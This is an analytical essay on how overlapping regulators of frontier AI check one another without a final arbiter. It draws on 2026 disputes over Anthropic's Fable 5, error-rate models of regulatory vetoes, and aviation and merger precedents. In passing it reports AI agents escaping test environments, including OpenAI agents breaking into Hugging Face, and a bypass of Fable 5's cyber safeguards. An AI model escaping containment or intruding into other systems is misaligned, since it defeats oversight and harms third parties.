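# Checks among overlapping regulators of frontier AI when none has the final say

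## What it means for regulators to overlap with no final arbiter

Several public bodies have legal power over the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These bodies answer to different legislatures and courts, and often nobody can settle a disagreement for all of them. The two questions here are whether the other regulators can stop one that goes too far, and whether any of them will step in where one does too little.

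In June 2026, for example, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. By December 2026, the following bodies could act on Fable 5 or on Anthropic.

| Body | Power held | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | Require an export licence before any foreign national gets access | The department itself, the President, Congress; federal courts within limits |
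| US Department of War (formerly Defense) | Exclude Anthropic's models from its systems and from contractors' work for it | The department itself, the President, Congress; federal courts |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and testimony; sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Federal courts; Congress |
| US states | Pass AI laws; sue under consumer-protection law | State and federal courts; Congress, by displacing state law (preemption) |
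| European Commission | Evaluate the model, restrict access to it, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The EU's courts |
| UK authorities | General powers, for instance over data protection and competition; no statute specific to frontier AI | UK tribunals and courts; Parliament |

Regulators have already used some of these powers. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes how the Commerce Secretary demanded a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Commerce itself lifted the control on 30 June, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The Commission's powers took effect more recently, on 2 August, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

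No single body can reverse the decisions of all six. The US Supreme Court can overrule the American ones on questions of law. The President directs both Commerce and War, so he can settle a dispute between them without a court. He has no such authority over the states. His executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override those laws over the following year was a statute. Neither the President nor the Supreme Court can overrule the Commission.

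### Regulators and overlap

Here, a regulator is any public body with legal power to make a company do something or stop doing it, whatever the body is called. The Department of War regulates to the extent that its exclusion order binds its contractors, who would otherwise choose their own AI vendors. In other respects it looks more like a customer, and a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, accepted that it may choose its own vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

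Voluntary schemes fall outside the definition. Ten days before the Commerce directive, President Trump signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models before release, but developers would take part voluntarily, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Their consent means less when another part of the same government can compel them. Before the licence requirement, the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official's remarks to Axios quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

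Regulators overlap when two or more have legal power over the same company, model or action. The overlap can be harmless when their authority is duplicated, but it can leave a company unable to obey them all when their authority conflicts.

Two regulators have duplicated authority when both may do the same thing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, one day after eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. OpenAI can answer both the FTC and the states, though it has to pay for two responses. If their standards differ, it can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one.

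Regulators' authority conflicts when obeying one means disobeying another. Complaints about such conflicts are easier to find than clear cases. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association. He said that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Although these demands are in tension, a company might well satisfy both by checking a document and then deleting it, and the laws concern online services in general rather than frontier AI specifically.

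A sharper conflict nearly arose over Fable 5. The Commerce letter forbade any transfer to a foreign person without a licence, wherever that person was. If Commerce had kept the control in place for another five weeks, the control would have conflicted with the Commission's new power to evaluate models. Under the letter's wording, Anthropic would have needed American permission to obey a European demand for access. If Commerce had refused, the company would have had to break either American or European law.

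Regulators can make opposing demands that are still compatible. The Department of War excluded Anthropic's models because the company insisted on restrictions against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic, the Department of Commerce acted because someone had found a way round the restrictions on Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Although one department objected to having restrictions and the other to weak ones, they were concerned with different restrictions, so Anthropic could in principle have satisfied both.

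### Overreach and laxity

A regulator overreaches when it acts outside its legal mandate, or when it acts within that mandate but disproportionately or for an improper purpose. The Anthropic disputes include an allegation of each kind. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld War's exclusion of the company, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent amounted to a charge that War had exceeded its mandate. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her argument that Congress wrote the supply-chain statute against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic objected to Commerce's action as disproportionate, saying that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people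 could use. Judge Lin found that War's measures had an improper purpose, which was to make an example of a critic.

All of these remain contested. Henderson's two colleagues read the statute more broadly and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier. In their view, the Department of War excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential. The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motive in the same dispute. Who decides matters a good deal, because people often disagree about whether a regulator has overreached.

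Laxity is the opposite failure: a regulator does not act on a danger that it has both the power and the duty to address. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An agency that does not act because it lacks such authority is not lax, since the gap is in the law.

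Ignorance is a separate problem, because a regulator can't be faulted for ignoring a danger it hasn't found. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the Commission, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in November that Brussels had learned from the press of some cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments. She also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report of the meeting, adds that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe.

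A more plausible accusation of lax enforcement concerns chips. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected smuggling of restricted AI chips. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, the agents continued until lawyers for Nvidia, which makes the chips, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026, after the case had become public. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

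Critics faulted the Commerce Department for doing too much in June and too little in November. Reforms that only weakened or only strengthened it would answer one complaint and aggravate the other. A regulator can also fail in both directions when it is captured, meaning that it serves the firms it regulates or some other narrow group instead of the public. It can then be lenient towards a favoured company and harsh towards its rival.

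### Three ways to lack a final arbiter

A final arbiter is a body whose decision binds all the regulators in a dispute and cannot be appealed. Whether one exists depends on which regulators disagree. The President is close to one when Commerce and War disagree on policy, but has no such role between Commerce and the Commission. The phrase "no final arbiter" covers three situations that people often confuse.

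Disputes between regulators in different countries normally have no arbiter. The FTC and the European Commission are both questioning Anthropic and OpenAI about their 2026 safety incidents, and no court could make the two regulators reach the same conclusion. They would have to resolve any disagreement through diplomacy, which may be difficult. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as early as December. It also warns of tension with the US President, who accuses the EU of targeting American firms. Officially, the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

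Elsewhere an arbiter exists but rules only on legality, not on the merits. Judge Lin struck down the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk but left the department free to buy AI from another company. A court in this role asks whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and gave reasons that its own records support, not whether it chose the best policy. The distinction is blurry in practice, since Lin also wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, which is close to a judgement on the merits.

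An arbiter can also rule too late, or a statute can bar it from ruling. The Department of War designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March 2026. The California court blocked the measure under one of them after 23 days, but only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the other, and its judgment came 206 days after the designation. *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes this division between the courts. The delay mattered whichever way the judges ruled, because the department had ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days (*D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, National Law Review, 2026).

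These positions call for different remedies. Quicker hearings would help a company in the last position, but they would do nothing about a disagreement between Washington and Brussels. Nor would they help anyone facing a lawful but foolish decision if the court reviews only legality.

### Polycentric governance

The best-known defence of divided authority began with American cities. Reformers in the middle of the twentieth century thought that a metropolis, with its many cities, counties and special districts, had too many governments, and they proposed to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, nicknamed the merged unit "Gargantua" and argued that nobody should call the existing pattern pathological before studying how it worked. They called the pattern polycentric, meaning that it has many centres of decision that are formally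 independent of each other.

The paper leaves it to evidence, case by case, whether the centres act independently in fact. That caution applies in Washington, where the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget. The Departments of Commerce and War and the FTC may therefore supply fewer than three independent judgements.

The 1961 paper treats many centres as a system to the extent that they take each other into account as competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to some mechanism that resolves conflicts. It does not claim that having many centres is enough to produce order. Sources differ on the wording of the last condition. McGinnis (2015), in the working draft *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, quotes the original as "central mechanisms", whereas a later reprint of the essay has "mediating mechanisms".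 The difference matters when applying the theory where no final arbiter exists, because a central mechanism, unlike a mediator, might be a final arbiter.

Competition, the paper's most hopeful mechanism, works only where a service's effects stay inside a city's borders. In Los Angeles County, new cities could buy policing or street-sweeping from the county, from neighbours or from private firms, and the rivalry pushed suppliers to improve. When harm crosses borders, as with air pollution, no community has much reason to bear the full cost of control, and each excuses its inaction by pointing to the others. In the terms used above, the expected failure is laxity. Frontier AI looks more like the pollution case, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test in July 2026 and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

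Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren held that there must be a means of settling conflicts of this kind, with sanctions if necessary, and they mostly described courts. Water suppliers in southern California that pumped from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts, whose decisions came to set many of the basic policies for managing water. Local governments preferred a judge to a higher-level administrator because the opposing parties define the issues, the judge decides one case at a time, and little outside control follows the judgment. But litigation could only divide the existing water, so the agencies had to bargain to bring in more.

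Los Angeles built an aqueduct and at first forced neighbouring areas to join the city if they wanted the water. Their opposition eventually blocked any new scheme that lacked their consent, a small, early example of weaker governments checking a stronger one. The later negotiations gave each agency a veto and held only while the parties were nearly unanimous. The agencies also tended to negotiate in secret and play down their differences, because the alternative was appealing to the state government, and every agency might then have lost its autonomy.

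All of this took place under California law, and the state's courts could bind each water agency and its legislature could change the agencies' powers. McGinnis's definition of a polycentric system requires an overarching system of law as well as many centres and overlapping jurisdictions, though he would prefer to speak more broadly of shared rules, norms and understandings. American agencies and states have an overarching system of law, but Commerce and the Commission have at most some shared rules, norms and understandings. Anyone who cites the 1961 paper to argue for leaving those two to settle their differences therefore has to say what would take the place of the California courts.

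The theory also leaves open whether a particular check will help or harm. An additional regulator with power to stop a model makes it more likely that somebody acts on a real danger, but also that somebody stops a harmless model. Similarly, a court that can suspend an abusive order can also suspend a justified one. The evidence on courts, public scrutiny and rival agencies therefore has to show which failures each check prevents and which it leaves alone or makes worse.

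## How several powers to block or clear a model combine

How often several regulators block a safe model or clear a dangerous one depends partly on how accurately each regulator judges and partly on the rule for combining their decisions.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising equally fallible reviewers of investment projects. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so an inventor turned away by one firm can still get backing from another.

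The terms "hierarchy" and "polyarchy" can mislead, because regulators with no common superior look like a polyarchy, but if each of them can stop a release, they let through exactly what a hierarchy would. Sah and Stiglitz note this equivalence. It is simpler to call the hierarchy's rule "any can block" and the polyarchy's rule "any can clear".

Many arguments for duplicate agencies draw on engineering, where it is easy to miss the difference between a backup and a veto. Martin Landau, a political scientist, began a 1969 article on redundancy in government with the example of an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation reduced to the minimum number of parts could not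 detect its own errors. But an extra inspector with the power to ground a plane makes it less likely to fly, unlike a spare engine. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Error rates under three rules

Suppose *n* regulators review a model independently. Each wrongly blocks a safe model with probability *f* and wrongly passes a dangerous one with probability *m*.

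If any one of *n* regulators can block a model, a safe model is released only when all of them pass it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is each regulator's chance of blocking a safe model. The chance that a safe model is wrongly blocked is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A dangerous model is released only if every regulator misses the danger, which happens with probability *m*ⁿ, where *m* is each regulator's chance of missing it.

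If any one regulator can clear a model, the formulas swap. A safe model stays blocked only if every regulator wrongly blocks it, which has probability *f*ⁿ. A dangerous model gets out if at least one regulator misses the danger, which has probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

For a majority, one has to add up the ways in which more than half of the regulators can be wrong. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a single formula that covers all three rules. If release requires clearance from at least *k* of the *n* regulators, and each clears the model with probability *p*, then the probability of release is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of

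C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* regulators out of *n*. Setting *k* equal to *n* gives "any can block", and setting it to 1 gives "any can clear". For a majority of three, *k* is 2.

As an illustration, take three regulators with *f* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.20.

| Rule | Safe model wrongly blocked | Dangerous model wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
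| One regulator alone | *f* = 0.100 | *m* = 0.200 |
| Any of three can block | 1 − (1 − *f*)³ = 0.271 | *m*³ = 0.008 |
| Any of three can clear | *f*³ = 0.001 | 1 − (1 − *m*)³ = 0.488 |
| Majority of three | 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 0.028 | 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 0.104 |

Giving three regulators a veto each cuts the risk of releasing a dangerous model from one in five to less than one in a hundred, but it also blocks more than a quarter of safe models. A majority vote makes both errors less likely than a single regulator's decision does, as it always will when the regulators judge independently and each is right more often than wrong.

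Each additional veto prevents far fewer dangerous releases than the last but adds nearly as many wrongful blocks. A second regulator lowers the chance of releasing a dangerous model by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of blocking a safe one by 9 points. A third lowers the chance of a dangerous release by only 3.2 more points and raises the chance of a wrongful block by another 8.1. With six such regulators, dangerous models would almost never be released, but 47% of safe models would be blocked.

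### One regulator that always blocks or always clears

The figures so far are for regulators who all make honest mistakes at the same rate. An overreaching or captured regulator may give the same answer whatever the evidence. In the next table, one of the three regulators does this, and the other two have the error rates used above.

| Rule | One always blocks: safe models blocked / dangerous released | One always clears: safe models blocked / dangerous released |
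|---|---|---|
| Any can block | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.04 |
| Any can clear | 0.01 / 0.36 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Majority | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.36 |

When any one of three regulators can block a model, a lax one does limited damage because the other two still catch 96% of the dangerous models. But if one regulator blocks everything, the other two cannot release the safe models. Adding more regulators with the same power can compensate for laxity, but it cannot undo an excessive block. Only the regulator that imposed the block, or a court or legislature with authority over it, can do that.

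A regulator can allow a model's release over another's objection only if it has the power to clear, meaning that the others must accept its permission. Neither the US Department of Commerce nor the European Commission has this power over the other, so European approval of Fable 5 would not have lifted Commerce's licence requirement. Within the United States, Congress could create a power to clear by letting federal approval displace state law. But if the federal agency then cleared every model, every dangerous model would be released, as the table shows.

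Majority voting limits both wrongful blocks and wrongful clearances, although a regulator that always blocks still raises the rate of wrongful blocks from 2.8% to 19%. But majority voting also requires someone who can make the outvoted regulator comply, and no one can do that across borders.

### How dangerous a model must be to justify a veto

The best number of approvals to require depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Sah and Stiglitz prove that this number rises as the mix of projects gets worse. A simple majority is best when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project chosen at random would break even on average.

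Their method gives thresholds for the three regulators above. Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous, and measure the harm of releasing it in multiples of the benefit from releasing a safe one. Switching from majority rule to "any can block" stops the release of 9.6 more of every hundred dangerous models but wrongly blocks 24.3 more of every hundred safe ones. Because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, the switch is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 250 times the benefit. If the harm is less than about 7 times the benefit, it would be better to let any one regulator clear a model.

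Once the harm exceeds roughly 9,000 times the benefit, even unanimous approval is too unreliable to justify releasing anything. Someone who thinks a frontier model might cause a catastrophe therefore has a reason to favour several vetoes, but a large enough catastrophe would justify a ban, which would make the reviews pointless.

These thresholds are calculated as if every decision were final, which often overstates the harm of blocking a model. If a wrongful block only causes a delay that loses a tenth of a safe model's benefit, the veto becomes better than majority rule at a harm of about 25 instead of 250. Delays can grow when regulators review a model one after another. Sah and Stiglitz point out that requiring everyone's approval in sequence takes the longest, because every successful project must pass through every stage.

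Few governments choose the number of vetoes by weighing errors in this way. Doran argues in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that overlapping federal programmes in the United States are mostly an accident of the committee system in Congress. Committees with overlapping jurisdictions protect their territory by creating and keeping programmes. More than a dozen federal agencies, for example, now share responsibility for food safety. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes, on theoretical grounds, that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best available rule.

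### Regulators who share a judgement

All these calculations assume that a mistake by one regulator doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Doran describes the same condition in the legal defence of redundancy: an aircraft's extra engines add so much reliability because each has an independent risk of failure.

Independence is hard to achieve even when people work separately. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having different teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. According to the software blog The Shape of Code, a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found that separate programmers sometimes made the same mistake, and later studies replicated the result. One suspected cause is that the teams all worked from the same specification, though the blog's author knows of no published study of that. AI regulators could similarly make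 the same mistakes if they all relied on safety tests a developer supplied.

Suppose that half the time all three regulators share one judgement, and the rest of the time they decide independently. The error rates are then averages of the one-regulator and three-regulator figures. If any can block, they wrongly block a safe model with probability

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.1855

and wrongly release a dangerous one with probability

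0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104.

Wrongful blocks are now rarer, because regulators who agree cannot each make a separate mistake, but dangerous releases are 13 times as common. The vetoes now let through 10.4% of dangerous models, exactly the same share as a majority vote of three independent regulators. They also wrongly block 18.55% of safe models, while the majority vote wrongly blocks only 2.8%. A shared judgement can therefore remove most of the protection that leads people to accept the drawbacks of vetoes.

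Adding more regulators does not solve this. However many there are, they release at least 10% of dangerous models, because half the time they act as a single regulator, which misses a fifth of them. Each added regulator also raises the share of safe models wrongly blocked, towards 55%. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a ban on all releases becomes better than relying on the three vetoes once the harm exceeds about 775 times the benefit, instead of 9,000 times.

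A regulator with different evidence or methods may therefore contribute more than a regulator with more staff. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* applies this idea to American law, where private plaintiffs and public agencies can often enforce the same rule. It includes the diversity of the enforcers among the factors that determine whether redundancy works.

### Regulators who rely on each other

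Regulators can also change their behaviour because others are reviewing the same model. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on duplicate agencies for treating each agency's actions as fixed. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backup can make a system less reliable if everyone leaves the work to someone else.

In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, when reviewers choose how much evidence to require, those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy because they know that someone else will check what they approve. It is likewise sensible for three regulators with the same aims and a veto each to be somewhat more lenient than a regulator whose clearance is final. They would then block fewer safe models and let through a larger number of dangerous ones than the table suggests.

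Sah and Stiglitz also describe conditions under which the simple calculation still holds. If each reviewer sees only a favourable or an unfavourable signal, and that signal is right more than half the time for both good and bad projects, then each does best to follow it, whatever the others do. The example above meets this condition. But their proof compares only reviewers whose decisions depend on their signal, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who approves everything and relies on the others to catch mistakes.

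If three regulators can each veto a model and their misses are independent, each would have to miss about 58% of dangerous models before the three together did as badly as one careful regulator who misses 20%. Far less carelessness would bring them to that level if all three skipped the same difficult test because each expected another to run it.

### Burdens that add up

Regulators often impose burdens such as fees, tests, reporting duties and document requirements without blocking anything. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model how such burdens accumulate. The "tragedy of the commons" arises when too many people may use a resource and nobody may exclude the others. In the "anticommons", a term they take from the legal scholar Michael Heller, the resource goes unused because too many people may exclude others from it.

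Their example is a car park near a village. Let *P* be the total price of parking and *Q* the number of cars, and suppose that demand is a straight line, *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Free parking would attract *a*/*b* cars. Now one person sells green permits at price *P*₁, another sells red ones at *P*₂, and every driver needs both. The seller of green permits chooses *P*₁ to maximise

*P*₁*Q* = *P*₁(*a* − *P*₁ − *P*₂)/*b*

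while taking *P*₂ as given. The best choice is *P*₁ = (*a* − *P*₂)/2. The other seller faces the same problem, so each charges *a*/3. Drivers pay 2*a*/3 in total, and a third as many cars park as would if it were free.

With *n* sellers, each charges *a*/(*n* + 1), and the number of cars falls to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it would be with no charge. One seller cuts the number to a half, three to a quarter, and six to a seventh. Each seller ignores the customers the others lose when it raises its price, so the sellers end up worse off too. Three of them together collect three quarters of what a single seller would.

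*Fragmentation in Property*, which presents a later model, also finds that underuse grows steadily as more people gain the right to exclude. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) disputes Buchanan and Yoon's formal model even on its own economic terms and rejects their conclusion that a single owner is best, at least for knowledge. In Buchanan and Yoon's example, a free car park is so crowded that using it is no better than parking a mile away, and halving the number of cars is efficient. Knowledge doesn't become crowded when more people use it. The objection matters for AI because models lie somewhere between the two, since each user needs computing power but does not wear out the model. How much of the fall to 1/(*n* + 1) counts as waste depends on how much harm the lost activity would have done.

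Regulatory burdens resemble the permit prices when each regulator imposes its own burden, the burdens rise with the amount of activity, and no regulator takes the total into account. Buchanan and Yoon mention an investor in Sardinia who wanted to build a resort with a hunting preserve and needed permits from several regional agencies, including a tourist board and a wildlife agency. An AI company is in a similar position if it has to run a different test for each authority before every release.

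Regulators differ considerably from the permit sellers, however. The sellers want revenue, whereas a regulator usually gains nothing from the cost of compliance. Buchanan and Yoon concede that a regulator can often refuse a permit only for cause, and they call the insight partial for that reason. A regulator also has no obvious reason to follow the rule *P*₁ = (*a* − *P*₂)/2, by which each seller cuts its price by 50 cents when the other raises its own by a dollar.

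Burdens also don't always accumulate, since a company can often satisfy several regulators by meeting the strictest standard. Many compliance costs are fixed, staying the same whether a company has a thousand users or a hundred million. Such costs may drive out a small developer but barely affect a large one's output. An outright ban doesn't work like a price, because the company can't keep operating by paying more. The formula 1/(*n* + 1) is therefore a warning about uncoordinated burdens rather than a prediction of how much AI activity six regulators would leave.

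### The Boeing 737 MAX

Other regulators later acted on the Boeing 737 MAX before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had the main responsibility for it. The FAA had certified the plane in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month, relying heavily on the FAA's work. The two reviews therefore shared much of the same judgement, and neither stopped a design in which software could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

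A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, although it estimated that December that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did. It cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, so it may have acted on the facts more than on pressure from abroad. Either way, passengers in much of the world did not have to wait for the FAA. As the calculation predicts, separate powers to block limited the damage from a slow regulator.

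The same powers then delayed the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, but that decision did not bind other regulators. Canada allowed flights from 20 January 2021 and EASA from 27 January. China approved the modifications in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, 26 months after the American decision.

As a result of the long review, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, limited how often and how strongly it could act, and separated some wiring. The FAA required new simulator training for pilots. EASA, which this time had insisted on examining the design itself, temporarily prohibited certain high-precision landings. EASA and Canada also added a procedure for silencing a distracting false alarm in the cockpit. Most of the required work was the same everywhere, so Boeing did not have to redesign the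 aircraft for each authority, and its task was much closer to satisfying the strictest regulator once than to satisfying each one separately.

It is harder to say whether China's two extra years of grounding the 737 MAX resulted from caution, error or its trade dispute with the United States. The extra grounding was less disruptive than a worldwide ban would have been, because the MAX was already flying elsewhere. An aviation authority's block normally covers only its own airlines and airspace. An AI regulator's block would be equally limited only if the company could separate the affected users from the rest, which Anthropic did not do when Commerce restricted Fable 5.

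### General Electric and Honeywell

Global companies cannot easily merge in one country and not in another, so any major competition authority can stop the whole merger. General Electric agreed in October 2000 to buy Honeywell, which made aircraft electronics and engines, for more than $40 billion. The US Department of Justice approved the deal on 2 May 2001, on condition that the companies sell Honeywell's helicopter-engine business and open some engine maintenance to a competitor. The deal failed despite this approval because the European Commission prohibited it on 3 July.

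On 14 December 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance ruled on the companies' challenges. It found serious errors in the Commission's broadest theory, that the merged company would drive out rivals by bundling its products and using General Electric's financial power. But it upheld the prohibition because the merger would have harmed competition in three narrower markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets, and small marine gas turbines. The deal had ended more than four years earlier, and even a complete victory for the companies would not have restored it.

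The case also exposes a weakness in the error calculation. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the reviewers share aims and differ only in judgement. But the US legal test was whether the merger would substantially lessen competition, and the European test was whether it would create or strengthen a dominant position. One authority may have misjudged the facts, but both could have applied their own law correctly and still disagreed. There would then be no single standard for a "safe merger" against which to count mistakes. The same will be true of AI if one regulator is assessing privacy and another military security.

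### Microsoft and Activision

Microsoft announced its $68.7 billion purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard in January 2022. The FTC sued to stop it in December 2022. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) prohibited it on 26 April 2023, mainly because it feared that Microsoft would dominate cloud gaming, in which players stream games from remote servers. The European Commission looked at the same market and approved the deal on 15 May, accepting Microsoft's promise of free ten-year licences that would let customers stream Activision's games on rival services.

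The British prohibition remained in place after the European approval, and after a federal judge in California refused in July to suspend the deal while the FTC pursued its case. Microsoft then had to offer the CMA a different transaction. It agreed to sell the French publisher Ubisoft the streaming rights outside the European Economic Area for Activision's existing games and those released over the next 15 years. The CMA confirmed its ban on the original deal in August, reviewed the new version, and cleared it on 13 October 2023. The purchase closed that day. In May 2025 a US appeals court upheld the California judge's decision, and the FTC dropped its case later that month.

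As in the Honeywell case, approval in another jurisdiction could not lift the block. The outcome differed because the CMA could consider a modified proposal within months, which let Microsoft negotiate while the deal was still pending. Whether the original prohibition went too far is debatable. The CMA obtained a stronger remedy than the Commission's licences, so its defenders can argue that the additional veto addressed a problem the Commission had missed.

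The anticommons model fits the negotiations better than the result. Each authority pursued its own conditions, and Microsoft had to grant licences to satisfy regulators in Brussels and sell rights to satisfy those in London. But the deal closed 21 months after its announcement with nearly all of it intact. A single merger can't test a prediction about how much activity remains under several regulators, because it either closes or it doesn't. That test would need evidence about companies that expected three reviews and never proposed a merger. The equivalent for AI would be evidence about models that developers decided not to build or release.

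## When rival agencies restrain each other and when they give way

Agencies that can check one another do not always want to. In *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that the best way to stop one branch of government from absorbing the powers of the others was to give the officials of each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator, for example, would defend the Senate because his own standing depended on its power.

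Agency officials often have a similar motive, since they care about their budgets, reputations and territory. But this motive leads them to resist encroachment on their own powers, not another agency's overreach against a company. If the Department of Commerce treats Anthropic unfairly, for example, the FTC loses nothing. Ambition can even protect a lax agency, because its officials may see a stricter agency's questions as an intrusion. Three formal models help identify when a second agency does more than protect its own powers.

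### Dividing what regulators know

A company may offer to pay a regulator to conceal a finding. A government can prevent the deal by rewarding the regulator for reporting the finding, but the reward has to match the company's offer. Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) shows that dividing the monitoring between two regulators can weaken this kind of collusion.

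Suppose, for example, that silence on one matter is worth $10 million to the company in some circumstances and only $4 million in others. A single regulator that sees all the information knows which value applies and can demand nearly all of it. A regulator that sees only part of the information, while another sees the rest, does not know which value applies. To be sure the company will accept, it can ask for no more than $4 million, so a reward of $4 million is enough to keep it honest.

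The regulator could still gamble on asking for $10 million. If the high-value circumstances are more than 40% likely, the gamble brings in more on average and the saving disappears. Laffont and Martimort's result therefore covers regulators whose offers the company accepts whatever its characteristics. The saving also disappears if the two regulators share what they know and bargain with the company together.

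The model deals only with capture, so the arrangement it supports would not protect against a regulator that overreaches in good faith. It is also in tension with the usual advice that regulators should share safety information because sharing makes dangers easier to find. Regulators could keep some protection against capture and some of the benefit of sharing by collecting evidence separately and comparing it only after each has put its findings on record.

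### Requiring both to agree

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) models an executive and a legislature that can abuse their power, and voters whose main way to discipline them is the next election. A simplified calculation shows why two bodies can be worse than one.

Say that taxes bring in 100 a year, and that officials value money next year at 80% of money now. An official who diverts *r* every year and stays in office gets

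*r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* + … = 5*r*

An official who takes everything at once gets 100 and loses the next election. Voters have to tolerate *r* = 20, because if they insisted on less, the official would gain more by taking the full 100 and losing office.

If two bodies can draw on the same revenue without asking each other, each could take whatever the other leaves, which is 100 − *r*. Voters then have to tolerate an *r* for which 5*r* = 100 − *r*, so each body takes 16.7 and together they take a third of the revenue instead of a fifth. In a related working paper, *Separation of powers and accountability*, Persson and colleagues warn that separating powers can hurt voters if it creates such a "common pool".

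One solution is to give the two bodies conflicting interests and require both to agree. For example, one body might set the total budget while the other decides how to divide it. The first body has little reason to inflate the total, because the other would control the extra money and voters would punish them both. This fails if the two can make a reliable deal to share the extra money.

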